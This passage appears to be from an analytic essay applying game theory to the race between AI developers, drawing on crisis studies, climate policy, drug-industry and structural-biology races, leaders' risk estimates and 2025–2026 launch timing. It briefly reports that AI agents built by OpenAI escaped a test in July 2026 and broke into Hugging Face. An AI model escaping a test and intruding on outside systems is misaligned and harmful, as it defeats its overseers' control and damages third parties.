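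Such a classification takes a lot of work. The archive of the research behind the book, *The Deterrence Project*, shows that a long project with access to decades of history produced fewer than twenty cases. The team wrote up thirteen crises in depth and studied three more without fully developing them: Bosnia in 1908, the United States and Japan in 1940–41, and the alert during the Yom Kippur war of 1973. They examined the Balkan crises of 1912–13 and the Syrian-Jordanian crisis of 1970 even less intensively.

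Coding of this kind can easily become circular. If a historian infers that a government preferred losing the dispute to fighting because it backed down, the game will "explain" why it backed down only because the historian used the outcome to choose the game. To avoid this, the ranking has to rest on evidence from before the decision, such as cabinet minutes in which ministers compare war with a diplomatic defeat. Even then, the coder has to decide which minister spoke for the government. The coders may also have been more likely to find games they already knew. Snyder had compared the prisoner's dilemma with chicken in the project's first working paper, which appeared in a journal in 1971.

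The choice of cases also affects the result. A quarrel in which both governments gave way immediately never became a crisis, so a collection of crises will include too few rivalries in which compromise was easy. Similarly, a study of AI developers that collected only dramatic launches and public quarrels would miss cases where two companies quietly waited.

### Two theories of the same climate policies

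Countries publish their climate policies, so there is less need to guess at what they did, but political scientists still disagree about which game the countries are playing. The usual account treats climate change as a collective action problem, in which every country benefits when others cut emissions but would prefer to leave the cutting to them. Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger rejected this account in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020). They reasoned that if it were true, governments would base their policies on what others did, and would do nothing without a formal agreement to limit free-riding. Their review of climate policies supported neither prediction. They argued that the real conflict is between groups that gain from climate policy and groups that lose from it.

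In *Comment*, a reply in the same journal, Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) objected that standard models of collective action make neither prediction, so the tests are not evidence for or against the account. Their objection does not require the earlier observations to be wrong.

A small example shows why. Suppose there are two countries, and each gains 4 from every unit of emissions that either of them cuts. A country that cuts *e* units itself pays *e*². If it considers only its own benefit, it goes on cutting until the next unit costs as much as it gains, which is when 2*e* = 4, so it cuts 2 units. The two countries together gain 8 from each unit, so they would do best if each cut 4. Their payoffs are:

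| | The other cuts 4 | The other cuts 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A country cuts 4 | R = 16 | S = 8 |
| A country cuts 2 | T = 20 | P = 12 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, with T > R > P > S. Each country cuts 2 units whether the other cuts 4, 2 or nothing, so neither is matching the other, and both act without a treaty. Aklin and Mildenberger held these two observations against the collective-action account, but here both follow from a textbook case of it. Countries that free-ride do too little, but they can still make some cuts.

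The distributive account can produce the same numbers. Perhaps each country cuts 2 units because its solar companies and environmental voters are strong enough to win that much despite opposition from its coal industry. The cut then depends only on domestic politics, so each country again cuts 2 whatever the other does. Because both theories predict these numbers equally well, we can't use them to tell which theory is more likely to be right.

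Other versions of the collective-action model predict different behaviour. If each extra cut is worth less once others have cut a lot, a country should cut less when its neighbours cut more. For example, if the next unit is worth 12 minus the total already cut, and costs are the same as before, each country cuts 3 units. If one then raises its cut to 6, the other's best response falls to 2. In a repeated game, countries may instead match each other's cuts because they fear retaliation. So countries in a collective-action problem may ignore, partly offset or match each other's cuts, depending on details that the name of the game doesn't specify.

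That flexibility helps Kennard and Schnakenberg defend the account, but it also means that existing policies do little to confirm it. Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) titled their reply *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*, and the burden of providing that evidence does seem to lie with the account's defenders, since showing that a test could not have refuted a theory does not show that the theory is true.

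A better test would offer the two governments in the example a binding agreement to cut 4 units each. If each now cuts 2 because it is free-riding, both should welcome the agreement, which would raise their payoffs from 12 to 16. If each cuts 2 because the coal industry blocks anything more, a guarantee of foreign cuts will not remove that obstacle, and they may well refuse.

Later work has tried to measure how countries respond to each other. *Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges to Reduce Greenhouse Gas Emissions?* proposes a Climate Reciprocity Ratio, which divides the reductions pledged by the rest of the world by those pledged by the United States. The paper measures each pledge against a forecast of what emissions would otherwise have been. The ratio is a useful summary of who has promised what, but it doesn't show whether one country's pledge caused another's. If the United States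 pledges one unit and other countries pledge four, the ratio is four whether the American pledge persuaded the others or they would have pledged four anyway. Cheaper solar panels or a summit deadline could have led all of them to make pledges at the same time.

Countries may also respond in some way other than matching. *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (Tingley and Tomz, 2013) reports that surveyed citizens of the United States and 25 other countries showed little enthusiasm for cutting emissions only if others did. They were more supportive of punishing polluters by other means, such as economic sanctions. A researcher who looked only at emissions would miss that kind of conditional behaviour.

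### Do rival laboratories react to each other?

Companies racing to make a discovery resemble AI developers more than countries do, and some have let economists see their internal figures. *Racing To Invest?* (Cockburn and Henderson, 1994) used data on individual research programmes at ten large pharmaceutical companies, and qualitative evidence about how the companies worked, to test a prediction from economic theory. The theory predicts that if only the first company to find a drug is rewarded, rivals should respond to each other's investment by investing more, and may together spend too much.

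They found little sign of this. Rivals' investments were only weakly correlated, which is hard to reconcile with a simple model in which each company responds to its rivals' spending by raising its own.

Even a strong correlation would not have shown that the companies were racing. Suppose a university laboratory discovers that a protein causes a disease, and ten companies each put another 10 million dollars into finding a drug that blocks it. Their spending rises together, although none of them paid attention to the others. The discovery is a common shock, an event that changes every competitor's incentives at once. To detect a race, a researcher has to remove the effect of such shocks and see whether a company still responds when a rival changes its plans for its own reasons.

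A weak correlation also does not show that there is no race. In some economic models of races, past spending does not bring a company closer to success, and competitors learn nothing about each other until the race is over. They have no rival moves to react to, yet they may spend far more than they would alone. The pharmaceutical evidence therefore counts more against visible tit-for-tat investment than against competitive pressure. It also comes from only ten companies, in an industry where a second or third drug of the same type can still make money. Cockburn and Henderson had funding from four pharmaceutical companies and the Sloan Foundation.

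Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, compared structural biology projects that faced different amounts of competition, so they didn't need to observe reactions. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and similar molecules. They submit their results to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores each structure on objective measures of quality, such as resolution, the smallest detail that the data can show. The archive also has dates for each project, so Hill and Stein could tell when separate teams had been working on the same protein.

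In their model, a scientist decides how long to let a project mature. Waiting makes the work better but gives someone else more time to publish first. In a simplified version, the quality of a result is proportional to the months spent on it, and its value decays by 5% a month because the scientist is impatient. The best time to publish is then after 1/0.05 = 20 months. If there is also a 5% risk each month that a rival publishes first and takes all the credit, the best time falls to 1/(0.05 + 0.05) = 10 months, and quality falls by half.

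Real scientists who come second keep more than that, and losing is far from ruinous for them. A companion study, *Scooped!* (Hill and Stein, 2025), found that teams beaten to publication received 21% fewer citations and were less likely to appear in top journals.

Hill and Stein expected the most promising proteins to attract the most competitors, and haste to therefore do the most harm to the work on them. They estimated each protein's promise by predicting later citations from facts known before the work began, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. Teams working on proteins at the 90th percentile of promise were 4 percentage points more likely to be in a race than teams working on proteins at the 10th. They also finished more than two months sooner, and the quality of their structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

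Promising proteins might be harder to work on, which would lower quality even without a race. Controlling for complexity made little difference to the result, but the controls could have missed some of the difficulty. Hill and Stein therefore also looked at structural-genomics teams, which have public money to determine a wide variety of structures and care less about being first. Only about 20% of these teams' structures appear in journals, compared with more than 80% of other scientists' structures. Quality fell more steeply with promise among the scientists competing for priority, whereas difficulty alone should have produced the same decline in both groups.

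They also ran an experiment in which they asked researchers from several fields about a hypothetical project and randomly varied how much competition it appeared to face. Those who believed the competition was strong said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. Because of the randomization, neither the project's difficulty nor the researcher's character can explain the difference. But the researchers only said what they would do, so the archive's data are needed to show that real projects follow the same pattern.

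Other teams often repair hasty work later, eventually recovering most of the lost quality. But improving a structure usually takes a new experiment, which costs around $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion, or $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion under other assumptions about the cost of each experiment.

This is strong evidence that competition makes people cut corners, but it doesn't show whether scientists are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. A scientist who slows down when she has no competitor has nobody to beat. A scientist whose competitor promised to spend another six months on quality checks might do the same, or she might use the time to publish first. Her choice depends on whether R exceeds T, which an experiment could measure by varying the competitor's caution instead of the amount of competition.

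### What to ask and measure in AI

Plous's method would be easy to apply to AI developers. Each company's leaders would rank the four outcomes by their own preferences, then as they think each rival would. Researchers could then check each company's guess about a rival against the rival's own ranking. In the table below, the companies all prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, and would rather race than hold back alone.

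| Each company's own ranking | Its guess about the rival's ranking | Likely situation | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| R > T | R > T | Stag hunt with too little trust | Assurance that the rival will act on its preference |
| R > T | T > R | Perceptual dilemma | Costly, time-limited restraint that reveals preferences |
| T > R | T > R | Prisoner's dilemma | Penalties for racing |

The same bias that affects the arms-race surveys would affect the first column, because an executive is unlikely to admit that he would like everyone else to stop while his company carries on. People who have worked at two of the companies could give a second opinion on both, as the Australian and Israeli politicians did for the superpowers, but with better knowledge. Researchers could also assign scenarios at random, as Hill and Stein did. Half of a group of senior staff would read that every rival had stopped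 a large training run and that inspectors had confirmed it. The other half would read that the rivals were continuing. Both groups would then say what their own company should do. Their answers would still be hypothetical, but researchers would know what they were assuming about their rivals.

The lesson from the drug companies for studying AI developers' behaviour is to look at what rivals do after an event that directly affects only one developer, such as the departure of a research team. Events that directly affect all of them, such as an industry-wide government order, should be set aside.

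Developers that don't react to each other could still be in a prisoner's dilemma. In a one-shot version of the game, a company that is already racing as fast as it can has no reason to change when a rival speeds up or slows down, just as each country in the climate example cuts 2 units in every case.

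## What do leaders' risk estimates say about their payoffs?

A catastrophe would lower a developer's payoff in every outcome where any developer races, so a leader's estimate of its probability should help identify which game they are playing. People in the industry call this estimate p(doom), usually meaning the probability that AI causes human extinction. These estimates are hard to interpret because leaders rarely say what they assume about their rivals.

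### What the leaders have said

Elon Musk has kept to the same estimate of AI risk, 10% to 20%, for more than a year. According to IBTimes UK's *'Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years'*, he gave that range in March 2025 and repeated it to The Economist in July 2026. Sina's Chinese account of the July interview, *AI有20%的概率消灭人类！* (2026), says instead that the interviewer asked whether the risk was still 10% to 20% and Musk didn't deny it. The accounts also differ on what the risk is, with IBTimes UK referring to a severe outcome and Sina to killer robots bringing down civilization. In September, Senator Ted Cruz said that Musk had given him the same odds of AI destroying humanity, as reported in TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026). At a conference that month, Musk said the risk would grow as models improved unless companies took more precautions, according to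 Cumhuriyet. His older warnings, such as his 2014 remark about "summoning the demon", contain no estimate.

Amodei used to give numbers too. Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, puts Amodei's range at 10% to 25%, and Basir (2026), in *Can AI cause human extinction?*, gives about 25% for "extreme negative impacts", a broader category than extinction. But when CNN's Anderson Cooper asked him for a percentage on 12 September, Amodei replied that there was some chance of things going wrong but "it's not all that high" (The Tribune, *Chance that things go wrong*). He said that a flat 10% sounds like a roll of the dice and that he would rather distinguish between possible paths. According to the fuller transcript in NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?*, he thinks the risk is very low if the industry works together and higher than 10% if it takes the wrong path.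 He also considers going too slowly a wrong path, because the wrong people would then control the technology.

Altman has set a limit on acceptable risk instead of giving an estimate. In July he said that AI probably wouldn't kill everyone but declined to give a number, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026). In an interview that OKDiario's *Sam Altman, CEO de OpenAI (41 años): «Es inaceptable asumir un 10%»* dates to 11 September, he called a 10% chance of AI killing everyone by the end of the decade unacceptable. He added that OpenAI had never taken such a risk and never would, according to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*. *Quote of the day by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman on the dichotomy* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeats an older and much gloomier remark of his, that AI would most likely end the world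 but would produce great companies first.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in May 2026 that humanity had "little margin for error" over the next decade and that the public was right to be concerned, but he gave no number, according to The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at “species-level transition”* (2026). The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* reports that he later described the year's hacking incidents involving AI as early warning shots and said larger ones could follow within a year or two if security doesn't catch up. His colleague Lila Ibrahim told Fortune in August that the risk is "not zero" and that any specific figure is "just guessing", according to Basir. Shontell lists figures for Musk and Amodei but none for Hassabis or Meta's Mark Zuckerberg.

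Two people who give the same number may mean different periods. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". Shendruk (2026) quotes him in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, then restates his estimate as the chance by 2030. Altman's limit also refers to the end of the decade, about four years away. At a constant yearly rate, 10% over ten years is about 4% over four, so someone could agree with both Hubinger and Altman.

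Shendruk's main complaint is that p(doom) figures have no data behind them and gain authority only from looking scientific. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to invent modern AI, would partly agree. He told the BBC in September that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, but that 10% within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'*. The lack of data is a good reason not to treat the figures as measurements of the danger, but it matters less for identifying the game, because developers act on the risk they believe in, whether or not that belief is well founded.

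### What a probability leaves out

A small model shows what else we would need to know. Two developers compete for a prize worth 1, such as the leading position in advanced AI. If only one races, it wins the prize, and if both act alike, each expects half. A catastrophe destroys the prize and costs each developer a further *L*, which is 4 in this example. Its probability is zero if both restrain, *q*₁ if one races and *q*₂ if both race. The payoffs are then:

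- R = 0.5
- T = (1 − *q*₁) − 4*q*₁
- S = −4*q*₁
- P = (1 − *q*₂)/2 − 4*q*₂

Four pairs of probabilities give four different games:

| *q*₁ | *q*₂ | T | R | P | S | Game | Chance of both racing that gives a headline of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.05 | −0.20 | Prisoner's dilemma | 100% |
| 15% | 20% | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.40 | −0.60 | Stag hunt | 50% |
| 5% | 25% | 0.75 | 0.50 | −0.63 | −0.20 | Chicken | 40% |
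| 15% | 40% | 0.25 | 0.50 | −1.30 | −0.60 | Harmony | 25% |

A developer's best response to a rival that holds back depends only on *q*₁. Racing alone is better than sharing the prize safely (T > R) when *q*₁ is below 10%. Its best response to a rival that races depends on how much danger the second racer adds. If *q*₁ is 5%, joining the race is better than staying out as long as *q*₂ is below about 16%. If *q*₁ is 15%, that limit rises to about 24%, because staying out no longer protects a developer from much of the danger. In the last row, a developer does better by holding back whatever its rival does.

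The last column shows why a leader's overall risk estimate can't identify the game, because four leaders could give the same estimate and be playing four different games. Suppose a leader expects that either both developers will race or both will restrain. Her overall estimate is *q*₂ multiplied by the chance that both race. A leader in the first row, where *q*₂ is 10%, will say 10% if she is certain of a race, and so will a leader in the last row, where *q*₂ is 40%, if she thinks a race is only 25% likely.

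A risk estimate that specified that both developers race would be more useful, but it still might not identify the game. Suppose Musk's 10% to 20% were his estimate of *q*₂. At 10%, he would be in a prisoner's dilemma for any *q*₁ below 10%. At 20%, he would be in chicken if *q*₁ were below 10% and in a stag hunt if it were above 10%, so his range is consistent with all three games.

Amodei's separate risk estimates for cooperation and racing are more informative than his old percentages. If the risk is very low when the industry works together and above 10% when it races, he should prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing (R > P), which rules out deadlock. But he doesn't distinguish between one developer racing and two, so his estimates don't settle the other comparisons.

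Even R > P depends on what restraint means. The model assumes that waiting has no drawbacks or risks, but Amodei disagrees. He told CBS that a ban would deprive people of new medicines and leave the technology to China and other authoritarian countries, according to Cumhuriyet's *Anthropic'in CEO'su Amodei'den yapay zekanın gelişim hızına yönelik itiraf*. If mutual restraint carried a 12% risk for this reason, R would fall from 0.5 to −0.04 and the first row of the table would become a deadlock. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing development "infeasible and undesirable" but still argues for slowing it down. His payoffs may therefore form a deadlock if the alternative to racing is a full stop, but a different game if the alternative is a slower pace.

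### How much a catastrophe counts

The cost *L* matters as much as the probabilities, as it did in the LessWrong model. Racing alone is better than mutual restraint when *q*₁ is below 0.5/(1 + *L*). This threshold is 10% if *L* is 4 and 5% if *L* is 9.

Altman and Musk have both made remarks that hint at their values of *L*. If Altman would rather have half the prize safely than take a 10% risk for all of it, his *L* is above 4. Musk said in July that "even if there was a stop button, we probably shouldn't press it", according to NDTV's *Elon Musk Believes Humans Will Lose Control In A Decade*. If pressing the button meant that nobody got the prize, not pressing it would make sense only if P were positive, which requires *L* to be below 4.5 if *q*₂ is 10% and below 2 if it is 20%.

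These inferences are rough. Musk introduced his remark with "perhaps", and he expects AI to bring abundance for everyone, which is a larger prize than the half share in the model. Altman had strong reason to sound strict in an interview about doomsday. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports that he also said safety, not business pressure, must set OpenAI's pace and that he would gladly disappoint his investors for the good of humanity, but he gave up nothing by making any of these statements.

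A company might also care less about catastrophe than the person who runs it does. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that would lose only their future profits in a disaster. Each firm continually chooses its speed, from zero to a maximum, while safety research advances at a fixed speed below that maximum. Once the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate risk, there are two equilibria, one in which both firms race and one in which both keep pace with safety research, much as in a stag hunt. At high risk, keeping pace with safety research is the only equilibrium.

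Their formulas show how much risk such firms would accept. Suppose that profits grow by 20% a year if both firms race and by 10% if both keep pace with safety research, and that the firms discount future profits at 25% a year. If the firms are level with each other and with safety research, each values the slower path at 1/(0.25 − 0.10), or about 6.7 times its current yearly profit, and racing with a 5% yearly risk of disaster at 1/(0.25 − 0.20 + 0.05), or 10 times. Both firms prefer the slower path only when the risk exceeds 10% a year. A firm that cares only about profit would thus choose joint racing at a 5% yearly risk, which adds up to almost 40% over ten years. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that counted any of the harm to society would slow down more readily.

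Their model also drops the assumption that restraint removes the danger. Systems already ahead of safety research remain dangerous during a pause until that research catches up. A leader who thinks today's models are already too capable should therefore put the risk well above zero even in a world where everyone stops.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion about high risk. He argues that the size of a catastrophe won't deter racers if it would hit the winner and the loser equally. The two-developer model shows why. If a second racer adds no danger, *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the same number *q*, and the advantage of racing against a racer is

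P − S = (1 − *q*)/2 − 4*q* + 4*q* = (1 − *q*)/2.

The harm from the catastrophe cancels out. At a risk of 15%, P is −0.18 and S is −0.6, so racing is still the best reply to racing, even though both developers expect a loss. Tan calls the conditions under which this happens the "suicide region" and finds that the region widens as the potential catastrophe gets worse.

The risk cancels only if a second racer doesn't add to it and the rival is already racing. If a second racer raised the risk from 15% to 40%, as in the last row of the table, a developer would do better to stay out. If the rival holds back, the risk doesn't cancel, because the developer can avoid the catastrophe by holding back too. Tan's result is therefore compatible with the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, in which a large enough risk turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Tan explains that the countries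 in that model choose before the race has begun, while his players are already racing.

Tan also predicts that "warning shots", meaning disasters short of extinction, won't slow the race. A possible warning shot came in July 2026, when AI agents built by OpenAI escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gives that attack as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. Altman called his company's response its "biggest single redirection" in safeguards and policy, according to Mint. So the incident changed at least what the leaders say. In the table, a leader who raised *q*₁ from 5% to 15% and *q*₂ from 10% to 20% after such an event would move from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt. She would still race against a rival she distrusted, which would seem to confirm Tan's prediction, but assurance that the rival would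 hold back could now persuade her to do the same.

### Believing oneself the safer developer

Amodei rejects the assumption, used so far, that both developers are equally dangerous. In his November essay he writes that the danger depends largely on AI's builders and the societies that govern it, and that the right choices can make the danger very small. He also thinks a careful developer can make AI safer overall than it would be without that developer.

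A developer that believes this about itself will calculate T from its own risk and S from its rival's. In the table's stag hunt, racing alone carries a 15% risk. If a developer thinks that figure applies to its rival but its own risk is only 5%, T rises from 0.25 to 0.75. Racing is then the better reply to restraint, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The game of chicken also becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the developer thinks its rival's risk is 20% instead of 5%. S then falls from −0.2 to −0.8, which makes racing the better reply to a rival that races.

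Two rivals can each hold this belief about the other. Both then race, although at most one of them can be right. An outsider who put the risk from each developer at 15% would see a stag hunt and recommend that they reassure each other about their intentions. Reassurance wouldn't help, because each would still think it safe to race alone. Each would first have to learn that it is no safer than its rival, perhaps from evaluators with access to both companies.

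The belief can even make a developer race when it doesn't care about the prize. Suppose a company wants only to avoid catastrophe, and puts the risk at 5% if it races alone, 15% if only its rival races, and 12% if both do. Without the prize, and with *L* still at 4, its payoffs are R = 0, T = −0.2, P = −0.48 and S = −0.6, which make the game a stag hunt. The company would much rather that nobody raced, but if its rival races, it races too, to cut the risk from 15% to 12%.

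Anthropic describes itself in similar terms, but Amodei denies that its strategy, which he calls a race to the top, means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He says it means that rivals will copy good practices, for instance after losing job candidates to a company known for them. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

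The blogger thezvi disputes that last point. If Anthropic's participation makes others race harder, and the safety practices it spreads are inadequate, then joining could raise the risk. At 18% instead of 12%, P would be −0.72, and a company that cared only about catastrophe should stay out. thezvi also objects that Amodei asserts without argument that careful building makes the risk small, and that he has to believe this because nothing else could justify Anthropic's strategy. The belief could still be true, but Anthropic has a strong motive to underestimate the number that matters most for its choice. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to think safe AI was impossible, but thezvi sees no explanation of how he would find out.

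### Are the warnings sincere?

If the leaders don't believe their own warnings, all these calculations use the wrong numbers. Suppose a leader publicly warns of catastrophe but privately puts the risk from a joint race at 1%. If each developer would lose a tenth of the prize by waiting, R is 0.4 and P is 0.455. Mutual racing is then better than mutual restraint, and the game is deadlock if the risk from racing alone is no higher. With these numbers, deadlock requires *q*₂ to be below about 2%, so whether it can be dismissed depends on whether the leaders are sincere.

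Critics most often say the warnings are advertising. Quartz described an essay by Amodei as a positioning statement that presents Anthropic as the only company publicly expressing concern, and called its timing "marketing-grade" because an update to the company's chatbot came out the same day. But it acknowledged that the argument might be sincere. Other critics say that describing a product as able to kill everyone helps sell it by making it sound powerful, that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, or that the companies want rules that favour them.

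The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026) replies to these critics in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He first points out that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. His main evidence is a 2024 survey in which the research group AI Impacts questioned 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority. He also cites Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning. The third, Yann LeCun, isn't worried and runs an AI company valued at $3 billion, so not every AI company needs talk of extinction to attract money.

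His second argument is that Amodei voiced this worry before Anthropic existed, so he cannot have invented it to promote the company. Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, when OpenAI did not exist and he had no job in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said in a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and that he hoped they could cooperate.

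The argument about timing bears more directly on Amodei than the survey does. The survey shows that concern about extinction is common among researchers, which makes it more plausible that an executive shares it, but it can't show what any particular executive thinks. The respondents were also estimating the chance of a broader disaster than extinction, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. The record from 2013 and 2017 concerns Amodei himself, but it doesn't show how likely he now thinks a catastrophe is, and he could sincerely believe in the danger and still time his statements to help sales. Alexander calls the marketing stories "clearly false", which is fair as a response to the claim that leaders made up the danger, but too strong as a response to the claim that commercial interests influence what they say and when.

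The risk estimates that leaders give in public may also be too low. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words for the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private, as quoted by NDTV. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares by leaving, which makes it harder to dismiss his account as marketing, although he may have heard mostly from colleagues who shared his fears. Amodei has made a similar accusation. The headline of his September interview, in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, quotes him as saying that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks.

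Understating the risk would distort the analysis in the opposite direction from advertising. A leader who publicly implied that racing alone carried a 5% risk, but privately believed it was 15%, could appear to be in a prisoner's dilemma while actually being in a stag hunt. Rivals who believed the public figure would expect that leader to exploit any pause they made, so they would keep racing.

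## What do reactions to rival launches show?

A developer's reaction to a rival's launch is evidence only about whether it prefers racing while the rival races (P) to slowing down while the rival races (S). It would slow down in chicken but speed up in prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and deadlock, so even a hundred cases of companies speeding up wouldn't help distinguish those three games. Speeding up doesn't fully rule out chicken either, because a launch shows that the rival was racing in the months before it, but not that the rival will continue.

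An earlier launch also doesn't have to mean less safety work. Suppose a company plans ten weeks between the end of training and the launch, six for safety tests and four for pricing, marketing and server capacity. If a rival's launch makes it launch three weeks early, it can take those weeks from the tests or from the other work. The launch date is the same either way, but only cutting the tests makes the model less safe.

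### Code reds and shorter tests

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within a month, Google's management had declared a "code red", an internal emergency, and in February 2023 the company announced its own chatbot, Bard. Google already had similar systems but had held them back, partly because it feared damage to its reputation. The New York Times reported in January 2023 that Google also planned to reset the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI products, so it seems to have changed more than its release schedule.

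Google's earlier caution makes this case more informative than most. A company that holds back until a rival launches and then races behaves as it would in a stag hunt. But Google also had commercial reasons to wait, since a chatbot could take users away from its search engine, and it may not have known how many people wanted a chatbot.

OpenAI's reaction to the Chinese company DeepSeek is harder to interpret. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, according to the release calendar in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026). R1 imitated the step-by-step reasoning of OpenAI's models and was free to download, according to Fortune (2025). A week after the release, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on 31 January, but it had already said in December that it would do so around the end of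 January. Altman's post is evidence that he wanted to be seen reacting, but the o3-mini launch isn't evidence that OpenAI brought any release forward.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut back safety testing and now gave staff and outside groups only days to assess new models, citing eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months but gave testers only days for its new model, o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one tester calling the change "reckless".

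These articles all relay the same report, so they count as one piece of evidence. They also name different rivals as the cause. The Decoder and City AM mention Meta, Google and xAI, while TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) emphasizes DeepSeek. Eight sources make it likely that testing got shorter. It is less clear that a rival's launch caused this, because the two models compared were released two years apart. In that time a company can automate tests, or release models that differ less from ones it has already tested, although the testers' complaints suggest that efficiency was not the only reason.

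OpenAI declared its own code red after Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. Altman promised in a memo to release a new reasoning model the next week and said it beat Gemini 3 in internal tests, according to Fortune (2025). GPT-5.2 followed on 11 December. S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026) attributes a flurry of launches, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to Gemini 3. But Anthropic released Opus 4.5 six days after Gemini 3, which is far too little time to build a model.

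Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, denied that the code red had determined GPT-5.2's release date. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, reports that she said the company had worked on the model for many months, and that outside testers had had it for several weeks. Kahn points out that the model would then have been finished before the code red. It could still have been finished after the release of Gemini 3, which came out 23 days before GPT-5.2. Simo had reason to deny a rush, and she conceded that the code red helped with the release.

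The best-documented effect of the code red was on other projects, which Altman told staff to give lower priority than ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalization, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Tom's Hardware (2025). A list of launch dates would not show this reaction. On safety, Simo said that OpenAI releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed its protocols, but a company's own assurance is weak evidence. The launch may have come a little early, but these reports do not establish that OpenAI cut tests to make that possible.

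### The autumn of 2026

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta all released models within 72 hours at the start of September 2026, according to The CODEW's *AI Watch* (2026). Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) date Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 to 1 September, and Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) dates Astra to 3 September. OpenAI gave Astra to selected customers before a broader release, which shows some restraint on access but is little evidence of how long the company had tested the model.

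That month the leaders of the main American companies endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* notes that the companies kept releasing new products in early October. Those launches are weak evidence about whether the leaders were sincere, because the companies had probably trained the models before the endorsements.

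Launches came even closer together in November. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on 9 November, three Google models on 10, 12 and 18 November, and two OpenAI models on 17 November. It says OpenAI "answered". The list gives prices and launch dates but not planned dates or testing times, so it can't show whether OpenAI moved its launch or cut its tests. News coverage can even suggest the wrong order of launches. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* describes Fable 5.2 as moving past Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a widely used index, although by TecAdmin's dates Fable 5.2 came out a day before Carbon.

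Developers have a strong commercial reason to answer a rival's launch quickly. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* (2026) reports that among customers of Vercel, which gives software developers access to many companies' models, use of a typical model peaks within four weeks of its launch and has a half-life of about six weeks. If that half-life held exactly, a company that released nothing for twelve weeks would see use of its latest model fall to a quarter. Leads in capability are also short. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top place on the research group Epoch AI's index had changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks.

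These figures support P > S as far as revenue is concerned, although Vercel's customers can switch models more easily than most.

### How often launches coincide by chance

Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex within minutes of each other on 5 February 2026 (Oxford e-Research Centre, 2026). Companies that launch often will sometimes choose the same day by chance, so the timing may not be a reaction, although it looks like one.

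Suppose two developers each launch on eight days a year, chosen independently and at random. There are 8 × 8 = 64 ways to pair a launch from one with a launch from the other, and each pair has a 1 in 365 chance of falling on the same day. The expected number of same-day pairs is therefore 64/365, or about 0.18 a year. The table gives this figure and some variations.

| Assumption | Expected pairs a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
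|---|---|---|
| Two developers, same day | 0.18 | 16% |
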